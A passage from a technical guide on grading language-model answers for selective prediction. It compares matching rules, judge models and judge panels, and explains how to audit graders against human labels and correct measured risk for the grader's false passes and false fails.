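When the reference is a two-word name, a correct answer scores above 0.5 only if it has at most five words, above 0.3 only if it has at most 11, and above 0.1 only if it has at most 37. But a wrong answer that changes k words of an r-word reference and keeps the rest scores (r − k)/r, which approaches 1 as the reference gets longer. In the earlier table, the correct answer about Tom Felton scored 0.27 and the wrong one about Rupert Grint scored 0.78, so any cut-off low enough to accept the correct answer also accepts the wrong one.

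The best cut-off varies between datasets. Ilia and Aziz compared graders with human labels on 100 TriviaQA questions answered by Llama-3.1-8B. ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.1 agreed well with the human labels, in the same group as two judge models, while ROUGE-L at 0.3 was mediocre and exact match was poor. In *CFMatch*, Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024) labelled 1,688 answers to ROPES, a reading test whose questions often ask the reader to choose between two similar things, such as "planet A" and "planet B". Token F1 disagreed with their labels on 51 answers at a cut-off of 0.5, compared with 303 at 0.3 and 100 at 0.7. A low cut-off suits TriviaQA because a correct answer written as a full sentence may score low against a two-word reference. On ROPES, a wrong answer can easily share half its words with the right one, so a low cut-off would accept it.

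Using recall alone removes the penalty for length. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) tests a recall version of ROUGE-L alongside the usual one. With recall, as with containment, an answer of any length that includes "Tom Felton" gets full marks, even "Rupert Grint, not Tom Felton".

Other researchers report results at several cut-offs. *Semantic Density* varies the ROUGE-L cut-off from 0.1 to 1.0, and *FUSE* (2026) does something similar for questions about images. This is a reasonable check for comparing confidence scores, because their ranking can depend on the cut-off. It doesn't help an operator who has to state one risk figure, since the results don't show which cut-off gives the right labels. The operator can only find that out by comparing the labels with human labels on their own questions.

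### CFMatch, a small trained matcher

CFMatch replaces the fixed cut-off with one that depends on the question. Li and colleagues adapted rules for judging answers from quiz competitions, including the American television show *Jeopardy!*. They used GPT-4 to write examples of the rules and kept 3,989 after checking them. They then added 9,090 examples from an existing dataset with human labels, and their own labelled answers to ROPES.

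The matcher is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. Its features are the words of the question, reference and answer, weighted by how distinctive they are, plus the token precision, recall and F1. It can therefore learn to require more overlap for some kinds of question than for others.

In an example from the later *PEDANTS*, by the same group, "Joseph Biden" for "Joe Biden" and "2021" for "Jan 20, 2021" both have an F1 of 0.5. Under the quiz rules, the name is correct but the date is wrong, because a "when" question with a full date as its reference needs the full date. *PEDANTS* first predicts the question type and which rule applies, then uses both predictions to decide whether the answer is correct.

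The main gain was speed. CFMatch, which takes up less than a megabyte, graded 10,210 answers in 14 seconds on an ordinary processor. A matcher built on BERT, a much larger neural network, took 98 minutes on the same processor and 10 minutes on a graphics card. Exact match took two seconds.

The gain in accuracy is harder to judge. Li and colleagues tested CFMatch on 371 difficult answers from *Jeopardy!* contestants, many of which the show's judges had first ruled on wrongly. CFMatch agreed with the final expert ruling on 36.4% of them, 18 answers more than exact match (31.5%), while token F1 with a cut-off of 0.5 agreed on 29.7%. Exact match marked every answer wrong, so it agreed with the experts only on the 31.5% they rejected. A rule that accepted every answer would have scored 68.5%. The test shows that such answers are hard for all of these rules, but gives little evidence of how CFMatch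 does on ordinary ones.

CFMatch and *PEDANTS* are also limited to the words in their training data. If neither "cold" nor "chilly" appears there, *PEDANTS* can compare them only by word overlap, which is zero. Someone grading a few thousand answers once has little reason to accept this limitation for speed, but the tradeoff makes more sense when a program has to grade millions of answers during training.

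### When matching is good enough

Matching works best when the answer can take few forms. Li and colleagues found in *PEDANTS* that exact match and token F1 agreed well with human judgements on datasets with short factual answers, and much less well on datasets with longer ones. An operator can often shorten answers by asking for only a name, number or date, or by showing the model examples. When Kamalloo and colleagues gave InstructGPT 64 examples, its exact-match score rose from 12.6% to 33.9%, but its accuracy by human judgement rose only from 71.4% to 75.8%, so most of the improvement was in format. Even with the examples, exact match still marked about 55% of the correct answers wrong.

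Numbers and dates need a program that compares their values, because the same value can be written in different ways. Wang and colleagues give the example of "September 8, 2010", which does not match "8 September 2010" under containment. Converting both to a standard date format fixes this. For numbers, a program can convert units, remove thousands separators and check whether the value is within the operator's allowed range. Word overlap is a bad rule for both numbers and dates, because changing one digit can make an answer wrong while most of the words still match.

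For names and short phrases, the operator can write the reference as a regular expression, a pattern that allows several spellings or wordings. Kamalloo and colleagues tested this on 444 questions from CuratedTREC, a dataset that stores its references in this form. The patterns ranked the systems in the same order as people did, apart from the two versions of InstructGPT, but the scores were 9.9 percentage points too low on average. Someone also has to write a pattern for every question and think of the variants in advance.

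Matching can also save work as a first step. In EVOUNA's Natural Questions answers, exact match or containment passed 59%, and people rejected only about 2% of those. An operator could accept these answers and send only the other 41%, about a third of which were correct, to a judge model or a person. This works less well if the model lists several guesses, because containment passes the whole list if any guess matches.

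All of these rules depend on the reference answer. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) notes that comparison with references can miss correct answers that are less specific or that give only some of several valid items. If the reference answer to "Name a country that borders Switzerland" is "Austria", the correct answer "Liechtenstein" fails exact match, token F1, ROUGE-L and entailment. It may pass on embedding similarity because both are small Alpine countries, but the incorrect answer "Slovenia" may pass too.

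## Grading with a judge model

Unlike a matching rule, a judge model can accept "Liechtenstein" when the stored answer is "Austria", because it may have learned in training that both countries border Switzerland. It can also find the relevant name in a long reply, regardless of the surrounding wording. But its verdict is a language model's prediction and depends heavily on how the operator words the instruction.

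### What the judge reads and returns

The usual prompt contains the question, the reference answer, the system's answer and an instruction that states the operator's definition of correctness. For an answer about the Harry Potter films, under a factual definition, it could read:

> You will see a question, a reference answer and a proposed answer. Mark the proposed answer correct if it gives what the question asks for and makes no false specific claim. Details missing from the reference are allowed if they are true. If the proposed answer settles on nothing, mark it not attempted. Reply with one label: correct, wrong or not attempted.
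>
> Question: Who played Draco Malfoy in the Harry Potter films?
>
> Reference answer: Tom Felton
>
> Proposed answer: Tom Felton played Draco Malfoy in all eight films, from 2001 to 2011

A program sends one such prompt for each answer, reads the verdict and stores it as the correctness label. The permitted verdicts vary. *SciEGQA* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025), a set of questions about pages of scientific papers, allows only "correct" or "incorrect". SimpleQA Verified has three labels and AA-Omniscience has four. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses "True" or "False" followed by a short explanation. Because a language model writes from left to right, an explanation that comes after the verdict cannot influence it, so the prompt must request the explanation first if the judge is meant to reason before deciding.

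The program that reads the judge's verdict can also make mistakes. If it searches the reply for the word "correct", it will pass every answer that the judge labeled "incorrect". Valjakka and colleagues avoided this by requiring a fixed format with a label of 0 or 1. They repaired malformed replies automatically and excluded only those they could not repair. Excluding a few replies does little harm, but if the excluded replies are mostly verdicts on long or strange answers, a person should label those answers instead.

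Some prompts break the definition into a series of questions. In one by Valjakka and colleagues, the judge first decides whether the answer matches the reference. If it does, the judge looks only for a contradicted or false detail. If it doesn't, the judge marks a fault if the main answer names a different person, thing or value. Under that rule, the judge would fail "Liechtenstein" unless the prompt also said that "Austria" is only an example.

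The same judge can also give different verdicts on the same answer, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Valjakka and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5-mini twice on 900 answers with the same prompt. It disagreed with the human labels on 124 answers the first time and 116 the second. An operator can reduce this variation by running the judge three times and taking the majority verdict. If each run has an independent probability p of being wrong about a particular answer, then

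P(majority wrong) = 3p² − 2p³

Grading an answer several times and taking the majority verdict makes a judge's occasional errors rarer but its consistent errors more frequent. With three independent grades, a 10% error rate on an answer falls to 2.8%, while a 90% error rate rises to 97.2%.

### Seven judges and 900 answers

Valjakka and colleagues tested how much a judge's labels depend on the definition in its prompt. They took about 100 questions each from TriviaQA, HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Three small open models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B) answered all 300. One person labelled the 900 answers for factual correctness, searching the web when the reference did not settle a claim. A second person labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 90.3%.

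The paper calls a wrong answer a "hallucination", so its "false positive" is a false fail and its "false negative" is a false pass. The first person labeled 401 of the 900 answers as wrong. These labels don't exactly match ordinary correctness, because vague replies and refusals count as free of hallucination and so are among the 499 "correct" answers.

The main measure is Cohen's kappa, which gives the agreement between two sets of labels beyond what chance would produce:

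κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two graders would agree if each assigned labels at random while keeping its own label proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two people had a kappa of 0.81.

Four of the judges were commercial models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano from OpenAI, and Claude Opus 4.7 from Anthropic. The other three were Qwen2.5-7B and two of the models that had answered the questions, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. Each judge used three prompts. The first applied reference faithfulness, which counted any claim the reference did not support as a fault, and forbade outside knowledge. The second applied factual correctness and allowed true details missing from the reference. The third added rules for special cases, such as a reference that says the answer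 is unknown, but did not consistently improve on the second.

GPT-5.4 changed the most. On the 300 answers from Llama-3-8B, the faithfulness prompt led it to fail 110 of the 166 correct answers, while it passed only one of the 134 wrong ones. It agreed with the human labels on 63.0% of the answers, and chance agreement was 46.7%, so

κ = (0.630 − 0.467) / (1 − 0.467) = 0.306

With the factual prompt, GPT-5.4 marked 20 correct answers wrong and 13 wrong answers correct, which raised kappa to 0.779. If a system had accepted all 300 answers, the measured risk would have been 81% with the first prompt and 47% with the factual prompt, against a true risk of 45%. The effect was larger on Mistral-7B's answers. GPT-5.4 marked 144 of the 147 correct answers wrong with the first prompt, and kappa rose from 0.021 to 0.619 with the factual prompt.

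Claude Opus 4.7 rose only from 0.712 to 0.764 on the Llama answers. It evidently did not treat most true additions as faults, even when instructed to. GPT-5.4 applied the same prompt more literally, so its false fails come mainly from the instruction. An operator can't assume that a stronger model will correct for a badly worded definition.

Adding up the error counts for all three answering models gives these rates:

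| Judge | False fails, faithfulness prompt | False fails, factual prompt | False passes, faithfulness prompt | False passes, factual prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76% | 15% | 1% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17% | 11% | 11% | 14% |
| GPT-5-mini | 51% | 12% | 4% | 16% |
| GPT-5-nano | 34% | 13% | 12% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 36% | 10% | 15% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56% | 19% | 12% | 30% |
| Llama-3-8B | 43% | 5% | 27% | 65% |

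For every judge, the factual prompt reduced false fails, the improvement Valjakka and colleagues emphasise, but increased false passes, the more harmful error in selective prediction. False passes probably increased because a judge applying faithfulness can reject an unsupported detail without determining whether it is true. Factual correctness requires that judgement, so the judge passes false details that it doesn't recognise as false. The increase was largest for the small open models, which generally have less factual knowledge.

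Llama-3-8B became almost useless as a judge, marking 65% of the wrong answers as correct. Yet it had correctly judged all six simple test cases for the factual prompt, including a right answer with a true detail added and one with a false detail added. A few easy examples are therefore not enough to show that a judge works.

Two further experiments support the idea that added details caused the false fails. In the first, Valjakka and colleagues removed the added details from answers they had graded with the faithfulness prompt. The false fail rate dropped from 52.9% to 23.2%, as 45 verdicts on correct answers changed from wrong to correct and four changed the other way. Added details therefore explain more than half of these false fails.

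The second experiment checked whether the factual prompt worked better only because it was longer and more structured. GPT-5-mini graded all 900 answers with a short and a structured version of each definition:

| Definition | Short prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reference faithfulness | κ = 0.41 | κ = 0.31 |
| Factual correctness | κ = 0.71 | κ = 0.74 |

Changing the definition made a large difference, while adding structure helped only slightly with one definition and hurt with the other. Most of the benefit comes from a sentence like this one from the short factual prompt: "Information absent from the reference is not a hallucination if it is true."

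Matching rules did worse than the commercial judges on the same answers, even though Valjakka and colleagues chose the rules' cut-offs using human labels from other parts of the data. Kappa was 0.35–0.47 for ROUGE-L and 0.32–0.49 for BERTScore, depending on the answering model, compared with 0.60–0.78 for the commercial judges with the factual prompt. The best ROUGE-L cut-offs were between 0.03 and 0.07, far below the usual 0.3 or 0.5, and ROUGE-L still marked 49% of the wrong answers as correct.

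An 11-billion-parameter entailment classifier, which tested whether the reference entailed the answer, marked 94% of the correct answers wrong. Lowering its cut-off from 0.5 to 0.01, the best value for these data, raised kappa from at most 0.05 to between 0.22 and 0.40.

All of the judges did worse on long answers. With the factual prompt, the three best judges disagreed with the first person on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), but on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. They disagreed on 20–23% of another 258 answers, which had hit the length limit and stopped mid-text. On the complete answers, these judges had a kappa of about 0.80 with the first person, close to the second person's 0.83 on a smaller sample. A good judge with the right definition can therefore come close to a second human grader when answers are short.

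### Judging without a reference answer

Users' questions come without reference answers, so an operator grading answers from real use may have to show the judge only the question and the answer. The judge then has to rely on knowledge from its training. Badshah and colleagues tested this setup with four judges of 4 to 14 billion parameters, on answers from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. They used 2,000 questions each from TriviaQA, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and PopQA. PopQA's questions often concern obscure people and things.

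The judges' verdicts were right 44–78% of the time, and accuracy was lowest when Qwen3-8B judged its own answers on PopQA. When the judges could read three web search results for each question, their accuracy rose to 68–88%, and Qwen3-8B's accuracy on PopQA doubled from 44% to 88%.

A judge model can also express confidence in a wrong verdict. Qwen3-8B answered that Steve Carell voices Jack Kahuna Laguna in *SpongeBob SquarePants*. The judge, Qwen3-14B, marked the answer correct and called it "a well-documented fact". Johnny Depp voiced the character, and the judge corrected its verdict after it was given the search results.

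Searching for every answer costs time and money, so Badshah and colleagues search only when the judge is uncertain. They measure uncertainty from p, the probability that the judge assigns to the verdict "True":

U = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

U is zero when the judge is certain either way and highest when p is 0.5. The procedure has up to three steps:

1. The judge grades the answer from its own knowledge. If U is at or below a first threshold, the verdict stands.
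2. Otherwise, a program searches the web for the question and adds the top three results to the prompt. The judge grades the answer again, and the new verdict stands if U is at or below a second threshold.
3. If the judge is still too uncertain, it abstains and passes the answer to a person.

This applies selective prediction to the judge. Badshah and colleagues set the thresholds by trying every pair on a calibration set with known labels. For each pair, they count the accepted verdicts and the errors among them, then calculate an upper confidence bound on the error rate. They choose the pair that accepts the most verdicts while keeping the bound at or below the operator's limit.

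The limit applies to the judge's wrong verdicts, not the system's wrong answers. If 10% of the system's answers are wrong, a judge that passes every answer gives the wrong verdict only 10% of the time but detects none of the wrong answers. An operator who uses the verdicts as correctness labels should therefore set separate limits for false passes and false fails.

With Qwen3-8B as both judge and answering model and a 20% limit on wrong verdicts, the judge could accept these shares of its verdicts:

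| Dataset | Own knowledge only | With search when uncertain | With search, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 93% |
| Natural Questions | 7% | 82% | 5% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 30% |

The correction in the last column is needed because the best of many threshold pairs may look good by luck. Badshah and colleagues argue that the correction is too strict, since neighbouring pairs accept nearly the same verdicts, and that the realistic coverage is closer to the uncorrected figures. The average error rate in their tests stayed within the limit without the correction. But only the corrected thresholds have the guarantee, and on Natural Questions they leave almost every verdict to a person.

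The 100% on PopQA is also weak evidence that selection works, because with search the judge is right about 88% of the time there, and accepting every verdict already meets the 20% error limit. At a 5% limit, none of the four judges could accept more than 21% of its verdicts on any dataset, or more than 2% on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. A better uncertainty score can help. A small add-on trained to predict whether Qwen3-8B's verdicts were correct raised its coverage at the 5% limit from zero to 71% on PopQA, but only to 2% on the two harder datasets.

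The search results account for only part of the gain. In a control experiment, Badshah and colleagues used the search prompt but left the space for results empty. Coverage on HotpotQA at the 20% limit was 57%, compared with 5% when the judge used only its own knowledge and 74% with real results. Asking the judge to check its first verdict, without the search prompt, raised coverage only to 7%. The search prompt includes an instruction to reject answers that the results contradict, which may make the judge reject more answers in general. That would help on HotpotQA, where small models are often wrong (72% of answers in Valjakka and colleagues' sample).

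The error rates depend on another judge, because Badshah and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B to decide whether each verdict was right by comparing the answers with the references. Valjakka and colleagues also tested this model, and with their factual prompt it accepted 30% of the wrong answers as correct. That rate may not carry over, since the prompts and answers were different. Either way, the limit applies only to errors as labeled by Qwen2.5-7B. The labels also affected coverage. With Qwen3-14B as the judge and a 15% limit, coverage on Natural Questions was 56% with Qwen2.5-7B's labels and zero with exact match, which counts many right verdicts as errors.

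Web pages also change. Badshah and colleagues repeated the searches for TriviaQA and HotpotQA about three months later and got many different pages. But the old thresholds still kept the average error rate within the limits, and coverage changed by no more than six percentage points.

If an operator uses this method to build a calibration set from users' questions, a person has to label the answers on which the judge abstains. Badshah and colleagues left such answers out of their experiments, but leaving them out of a calibration set would make the set easier than the questions users ask.

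### Mistakes that the judge and the answering model share

A judge without a reference is least useful when it believes the same falsehood as the model that wrote the answer. This is likely when both come from the same developer or learned from similar text. Badshah and colleagues' accuracy figures without search fit this explanation:

| Dataset | Qwen3-8B judging Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B judging Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B judging Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B judging Llama-3.1-70B |
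|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 71% | 77% | 78% | 72% |
| Natural Questions | 54% | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| PopQA | 44% | 68% | 61% | 64% |
| HotpotQA | 58% | 68% | 65% | 64% |

The Llama judge was 6 to 24 percentage points more accurate than the Qwen judge on the Qwen model's answers. On the Llama model's answers, it led by at most three points and trailed by six on TriviaQA. Another possible explanation is that the Qwen judge passes more answers regardless of which model wrote them, which would hurt its accuracy more on the smaller model's answers if more of those are wrong. Separate false pass rates for each pair of judge and answering model would help show which explanation is right.

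When the two judges had search results, they were within two points of each other on the Qwen model's answers. A reference answer should help in the same way, because the judge doesn't have to recall the main fact. In Valjakka and colleagues' experiment, where the judges had references, Gemma-2-9B marked 33% of its own wrong answers as correct, 28% of Llama-3-8B's and 40% of Mistral-7B's. Llama-3-8B did so for 63% of its own wrong answers, 51% of Gemma's and 76% of Mistral's. Neither judge was clearly more lenient towards its own answers, but two small models are limited evidence.

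Shared mistakes are especially harmful in selective prediction because the answering model is often confident about them. Suppose a system gives 100 wrong answers and the judge passes ten of them, a false pass rate of 10%. If only 20 of the wrong answers score above the confidence threshold, and all ten false passes are among them, the judge misses half of the wrong answers that reach users.

Choosing a judge from a different developer is sensible, but it doesn't make the errors independent. Valjakka and colleagues found that commercial judges with factual-correctness prompts had an average kappa of 0.78 with one another and about 0.7 with the human labels. Models from two developers therefore tend to disagree with the human labels on some of the same answers. Some of those labels may be wrong, since they come from one person.

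### Panels of judges

Yu and colleagues grade each answer with five judge models: DeepSeek-V4, Gemini-3, GPT-5, Claude-4.6 and Qwen3-235B. Each judge receives the question, the reference answer and the answer to be graded, and labels that answer "correct" or "incorrect" without access to the other judges' labels. An answer counts as correct if at least three judges label it correct. No single developer's model can decide the result alone, which is useful because some of the models under test come from the same developers as the judges.

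People independently graded 200 of the answers and agreed with the panel on 184, or 92.0%, with a kappa of 0.80. Given the sample size, agreement on all answers could plausibly be between 87% and 95%. The agreement rate also doesn't distinguish false passes from false fails.

If five judges made independent errors and each were wrong on 10% of the answers, the majority would be wrong on only 0.9%. For the majority to be wrong on the observed 8%, each judge would have to be wrong on about 23%, which seems high for models this strong. Some of the 16 disagreements probably come from mistakes that several judges share, and others from answers that people also grade differently, so adding more judges would fix neither problem.

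A single judge can have a higher rate of agreement with people. *Rethinking RAG in Long Videos* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2026) used one judge, Qwen3.6-35B, to compare free-text answers about long videos with references, and human annotators upheld 99.0% of its decisions. This does not show that one judge is better than five. People may agree with a verdict more often when they review it than when they grade the answer from scratch. Most of the video answers were also wrong, with pass rates of 11–37% for the systems in the main comparison, so a judge that failed every answer would have agreed with people most of the time.

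The individual votes can be more useful than the majority verdict. An operator who is worried about false passes could require all five judges to pass an answer, but if each judge independently fails 10% of correct answers, this rule would fail 41% of them. The operator could fail fewer correct answers by accepting unanimous verdicts and sending split votes to a person, though this would not catch a wrong answer that all five judges pass.

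## Measuring how often the grader is wrong

An operator can't tell from a grader's labels alone how many are wrong, so the operator needs an audit, in which people label a sample of the same answers. Comparing the two sets of labels gives a false pass rate and a false fail rate, which the operator can use to estimate the true risk. The quality of the estimate depends largely on which answers the sample contains.

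### How to run an audit

An audit has five steps:

1. Draw answers at random from those the system gives in use, and record each answer's chance of selection.
2. Give two people the written definition of correctness. They label every answer independently, without seeing the grader's verdict.
3. Ask a third person to settle their disagreements.
4. Count the answers in each of the four combinations of human label and grader label.
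5. Calculate the false pass rate and the false fail rate, with a confidence interval for each.

People who know the grader's verdict may accept it too readily, which would make the grader look more accurate than it is. Freezing the grader's labels before people start checking them prevents anyone from adjusting the grader to fit the audit.

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* followed a similar procedure with nine graders and 998 answers from EVOUNA. After the graders had scored every answer, people labelled 400 of them, including all 167 on which the paper's own grader, FactForm, disagreed with any of three judge models. The other 233 were a random sample of the remaining 831, so each counted as 831/233, or about 3.6, answers in the results. Without this weighting, the disputed answers would have counted for 42% of the results, although they were 17% of all answers.

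The two labellers saw only the question and the answer, and looked up the facts themselves. A third person settled 44 disagreements. In the end, 272 answers were correct, 112 were wrong, and 16 were abstentions or impossible to decide. Five of the graders had these error rates:

| Grader | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1% | 82% |
| Containment | 6% | 28% |
| PEDANTS | 32% | 16% |
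| Judge model with the references | 3% | 20% |
| FactForm | 7% | 8% |

Where these graders give scores between 0 and 1, the figures are average errors in the score. FactForm accepts an answer that matches a reference and otherwise checks it against a note compiled from Wikipedia. The judge model is given only the references, so it marks many correct answers wrong when the references omit them. Without the note, the average of FactForm's two error rates rises from 7.7% to 8.7%, which is still below the judge model's 11.2%, so the note accounts for only part of FactForm's advantage.

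Auditing only hard cases can help improve a grader, but it gives the wrong error rates. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reports that in one experimental condition, 67% of an automatic scorer's positive verdicts were right on 81 hard cases. In a representative sample, 23 of 24 (96%) were right.

### Why agreement and kappa are not enough

Suppose an operator audits 400 answers drawn at random from everything a system has answered. In this fictitious example, people find 30% of the answers wrong:

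| | Grader: correct | Grader: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: correct | 266 | 14 | 280 |
| People: wrong | 36 | 84 | 120 |

The false pass rate is 36/120, or 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of 23–39%. The false fail rate is 14/280, or 5%, with an interval of 3–8%. The false pass rate is less certain partly because it comes from fewer answers.

This lenient grader agrees with people on 350 of the 400 answers, or 87.5%, and has a kappa of 0.69. A strict grader that passes 6 of the wrong answers and fails 44 of the correct ones would also agree on 350 answers, with a kappa of 0.73. The true risk is 30%, but the measured risk is 24.5% with the lenient grader and 39.5% with the strict one. Agreement and kappa both combine the two kinds of error, so neither shows whether the measured risk is too low or too high.

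Agreement is especially misleading when most answers are correct. A judge that accepts most answers may then appear accurate even if it barely distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones (*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, 2026).

A real audit shows how much the direction of error can differ between judges. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, compared models trained to abstain with models that abstain below a confidence threshold. They used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to grade the test answers, and checked it and four other judges against human labels on 300 outputs:

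| Judge | Agreement | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 91.0% | 1 | 25 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 92.3% | 21 | 1 |
| GPT 5.5 | 92.7% | 8 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94.3% | 11 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.3% | 8 | 6 |

False passes here include abstentions that a judge marked correct. The few remaining disagreements were confusions between wrong answers and abstentions.

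gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 3.6 Flash have almost the same agreement, but gpt-oss-20b marks 24 too few outputs correct and Gemini marks 20 too many. The shares they mark correct therefore differ by almost 15 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude that a lenient judge does not explain the low risks they report. But they give counts instead of rates. If 100 of the 300 outputs were wrong, one false pass would be a rate of 1%, with an interval reaching 5%. The sample also included outputs at all levels of confidence, so it says little about the judge's errors on confident answers.

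False passes do more harm than false fails in selective prediction, but not in every use of a judge. *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark of open questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, found that its judge erred mainly by passing answers that human graders failed. The paper describes slight leniency as preferable to strictness for a benchmark that ranks models.

### From measured risk to true risk

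The grader marks two groups of answers as wrong: the wrong answers it catches and the correct answers it fails by mistake. The measured risk is their combined share:

measured = true × (1 − false pass rate) + (1 − true) × false fail rate

For the lenient grader, this is 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.245, which matches the table. The errors cancel only when

true = false fail rate / (false pass rate + false fail rate)

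which is 14% for this grader. Above that point, the measured risk is too low because false passes outnumber false fails. Below it, the measured risk is too high. Even a system that never made a mistake would have a measured risk of 5%.

Solving the equation for the true risk gives

true = (measured − false fail rate) / (1 − false pass rate − false fail rate)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judge models. It is most useful when the share of wrong answers changes but the grader's two error rates stay the same. Suppose the system now answers 10,000 harder questions, nobody labels the answers by hand, and the lenient grader marks 31% wrong. The corrected estimate is

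(0.31 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.30 − 0.05) = 0.26 / 0.65 = 40%

Its uncertainty comes from both the new answers and the audit. With r for the estimated true risk, m for the measured risk, n for the number of new answers, and p and f for the false pass and false fail rates, the approximate standard error is

SE = √[ m(1 − m)/n + r² p(1 − p)/(wrong answers audited) + (1 − r)² f(1 − f)/(correct answers audited) ] / (1 − p − f)

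Here that is 2.9 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about 34–46%. An interval that ignored the grader's errors would be 30–32%, which is narrow and excludes the corrected estimate. The audit accounts for 94% of the variance, so grading another 10,000 answers would hardly help. (The full formula from Lee, Zeng and colleagues also adjusts for small samples, which moves the interval by less than a point.)

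Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested the correction in simulations with 1,000 graded answers, 200 audited ones, a false pass rate of 30% and a false fail rate of 10%. The uncorrected 95% intervals almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values where false passes and false fails cancelled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. On real human votes about which of two chatbot replies was better, the corrected intervals contained the true win rate 95–99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

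They also show how to divide a fixed number of audit labels between correct and wrong answers. For the harder questions, their rule assigns about 210 labels to wrong answers and 190 to correct ones, which would reduce the margin of error from 5.7 to 5.0 points. However, an answer has to be labelled before anyone knows whether it is wrong. If 30% of the original answers are wrong, finding 210 wrong ones means labelling about 700, so the rule saves little unless many answers have already been labelled.

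Other methods use the same kind of audit. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines human and judge labels through constrained maximum likelihood, and *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the two error rates to adjust the pass mark instead of the result.

### When the correction misleads

The correction divides by 1 − false pass rate − false fail rate, known as Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes wrong answers as often as correct ones. An error of one point in the measured risk becomes 1.5 points in the estimate with the lenient grader's J of 0.65, and ten points with a J of 0.1.

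Besides a low J, another danger is that the grader's error rates may differ between the audit and the new answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues assume they are the same, which would let an operator audit a judge once and reuse the rates for every model it grades. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that reusing the rates this way can cause large errors.

Fiedler compared Google's Gemma 3 12B with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The judges read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the right option. Because the answer key gave the true labels, he could calculate the judges' error rates and the models' true accuracy. He estimated the error rates on a third of the questions and tested the correction on the rest.

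On the biology questions, one of the judges, Mistral Large, failed only 1% of Qwen's correct answers but 25% of Gemma's. It passed 60% of Qwen's wrong answers and 65% of Gemma's. Applying Qwen's audit to Gemma had these results:

| | Gemma's risk | Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 23% | +4.8 points |
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | 30% | −12.7 points |
| Corrected with Qwen's audit | 76% | −33.0 points |
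| Corrected with each model's own audit | 43% | −0.2 points |

The correction counted Gemma's many false fails as real errors and then magnified them. The uncorrected labels already put the models in the wrong order, and the shared audit made the gap much larger, with an interval of −49 to −19 points. Separate audits removed the false certainty, but Gemma's J was only 0.09, so the interval for its risk was 0% to 100%.

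Fiedler recommends checking whether J differs between models, but warns that a small difference does not prove that sharing an audit is safe. A small audit can easily miss a difference large enough to spoil the correction. On the mathematics questions, the interval for Mistral Large's difference in J included zero, and the two models' true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points. The shared audit still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, the automatic scorer's false-positive rate ranged from 3% to 33% across experimental conditions, but the audit was too small to show that any two conditions really differed.

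Fiedler had better results with PPI++, which starts from the human labels and uses the grader only to adjust them:

true ≈ human risk in audit + λ × (measured risk on all answers − measured risk in audit)

PPI++ chooses λ to minimise the variance of its estimate. If the grader is uninformative, λ goes to zero and the estimate uses only the human labels, so a low J does not magnify errors. On law questions, Mistral Large's uncorrected labels put Gemma's accuracy at 72%, when it was actually 33%. PPI++ estimated 37%, with an interval of 29–45%. On biology questions, PPI++ put the right model ahead but overstated the gap at 15 points.

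PPI++ needs an audit of the same model that it evaluates, so selective prediction requires a new audit whenever the operator changes the answering model, and probably after any change that makes answers longer or alters their style. For judges that grade the work of AI agents, *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) similarly recommends correcting the result only if the audit covers the kind of work in question and the judge is informative, and otherwise reporting a range of possible values.

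### Why the audit needs many accepted answers

Error rates can also differ between confident and unconfident answers from the same model. Suppose the system in the 400-answer audit accepts half of its answers:

| | Accepted | Rejected | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 188 | 92 | 280 |
| False fails | 4 (2%) | 10 (11%) | 14 (5%) |
| Wrong answers | 12 | 108 | 120 |
| False passes | 6 (50%) | 30 (28%) | 36 (30%) |

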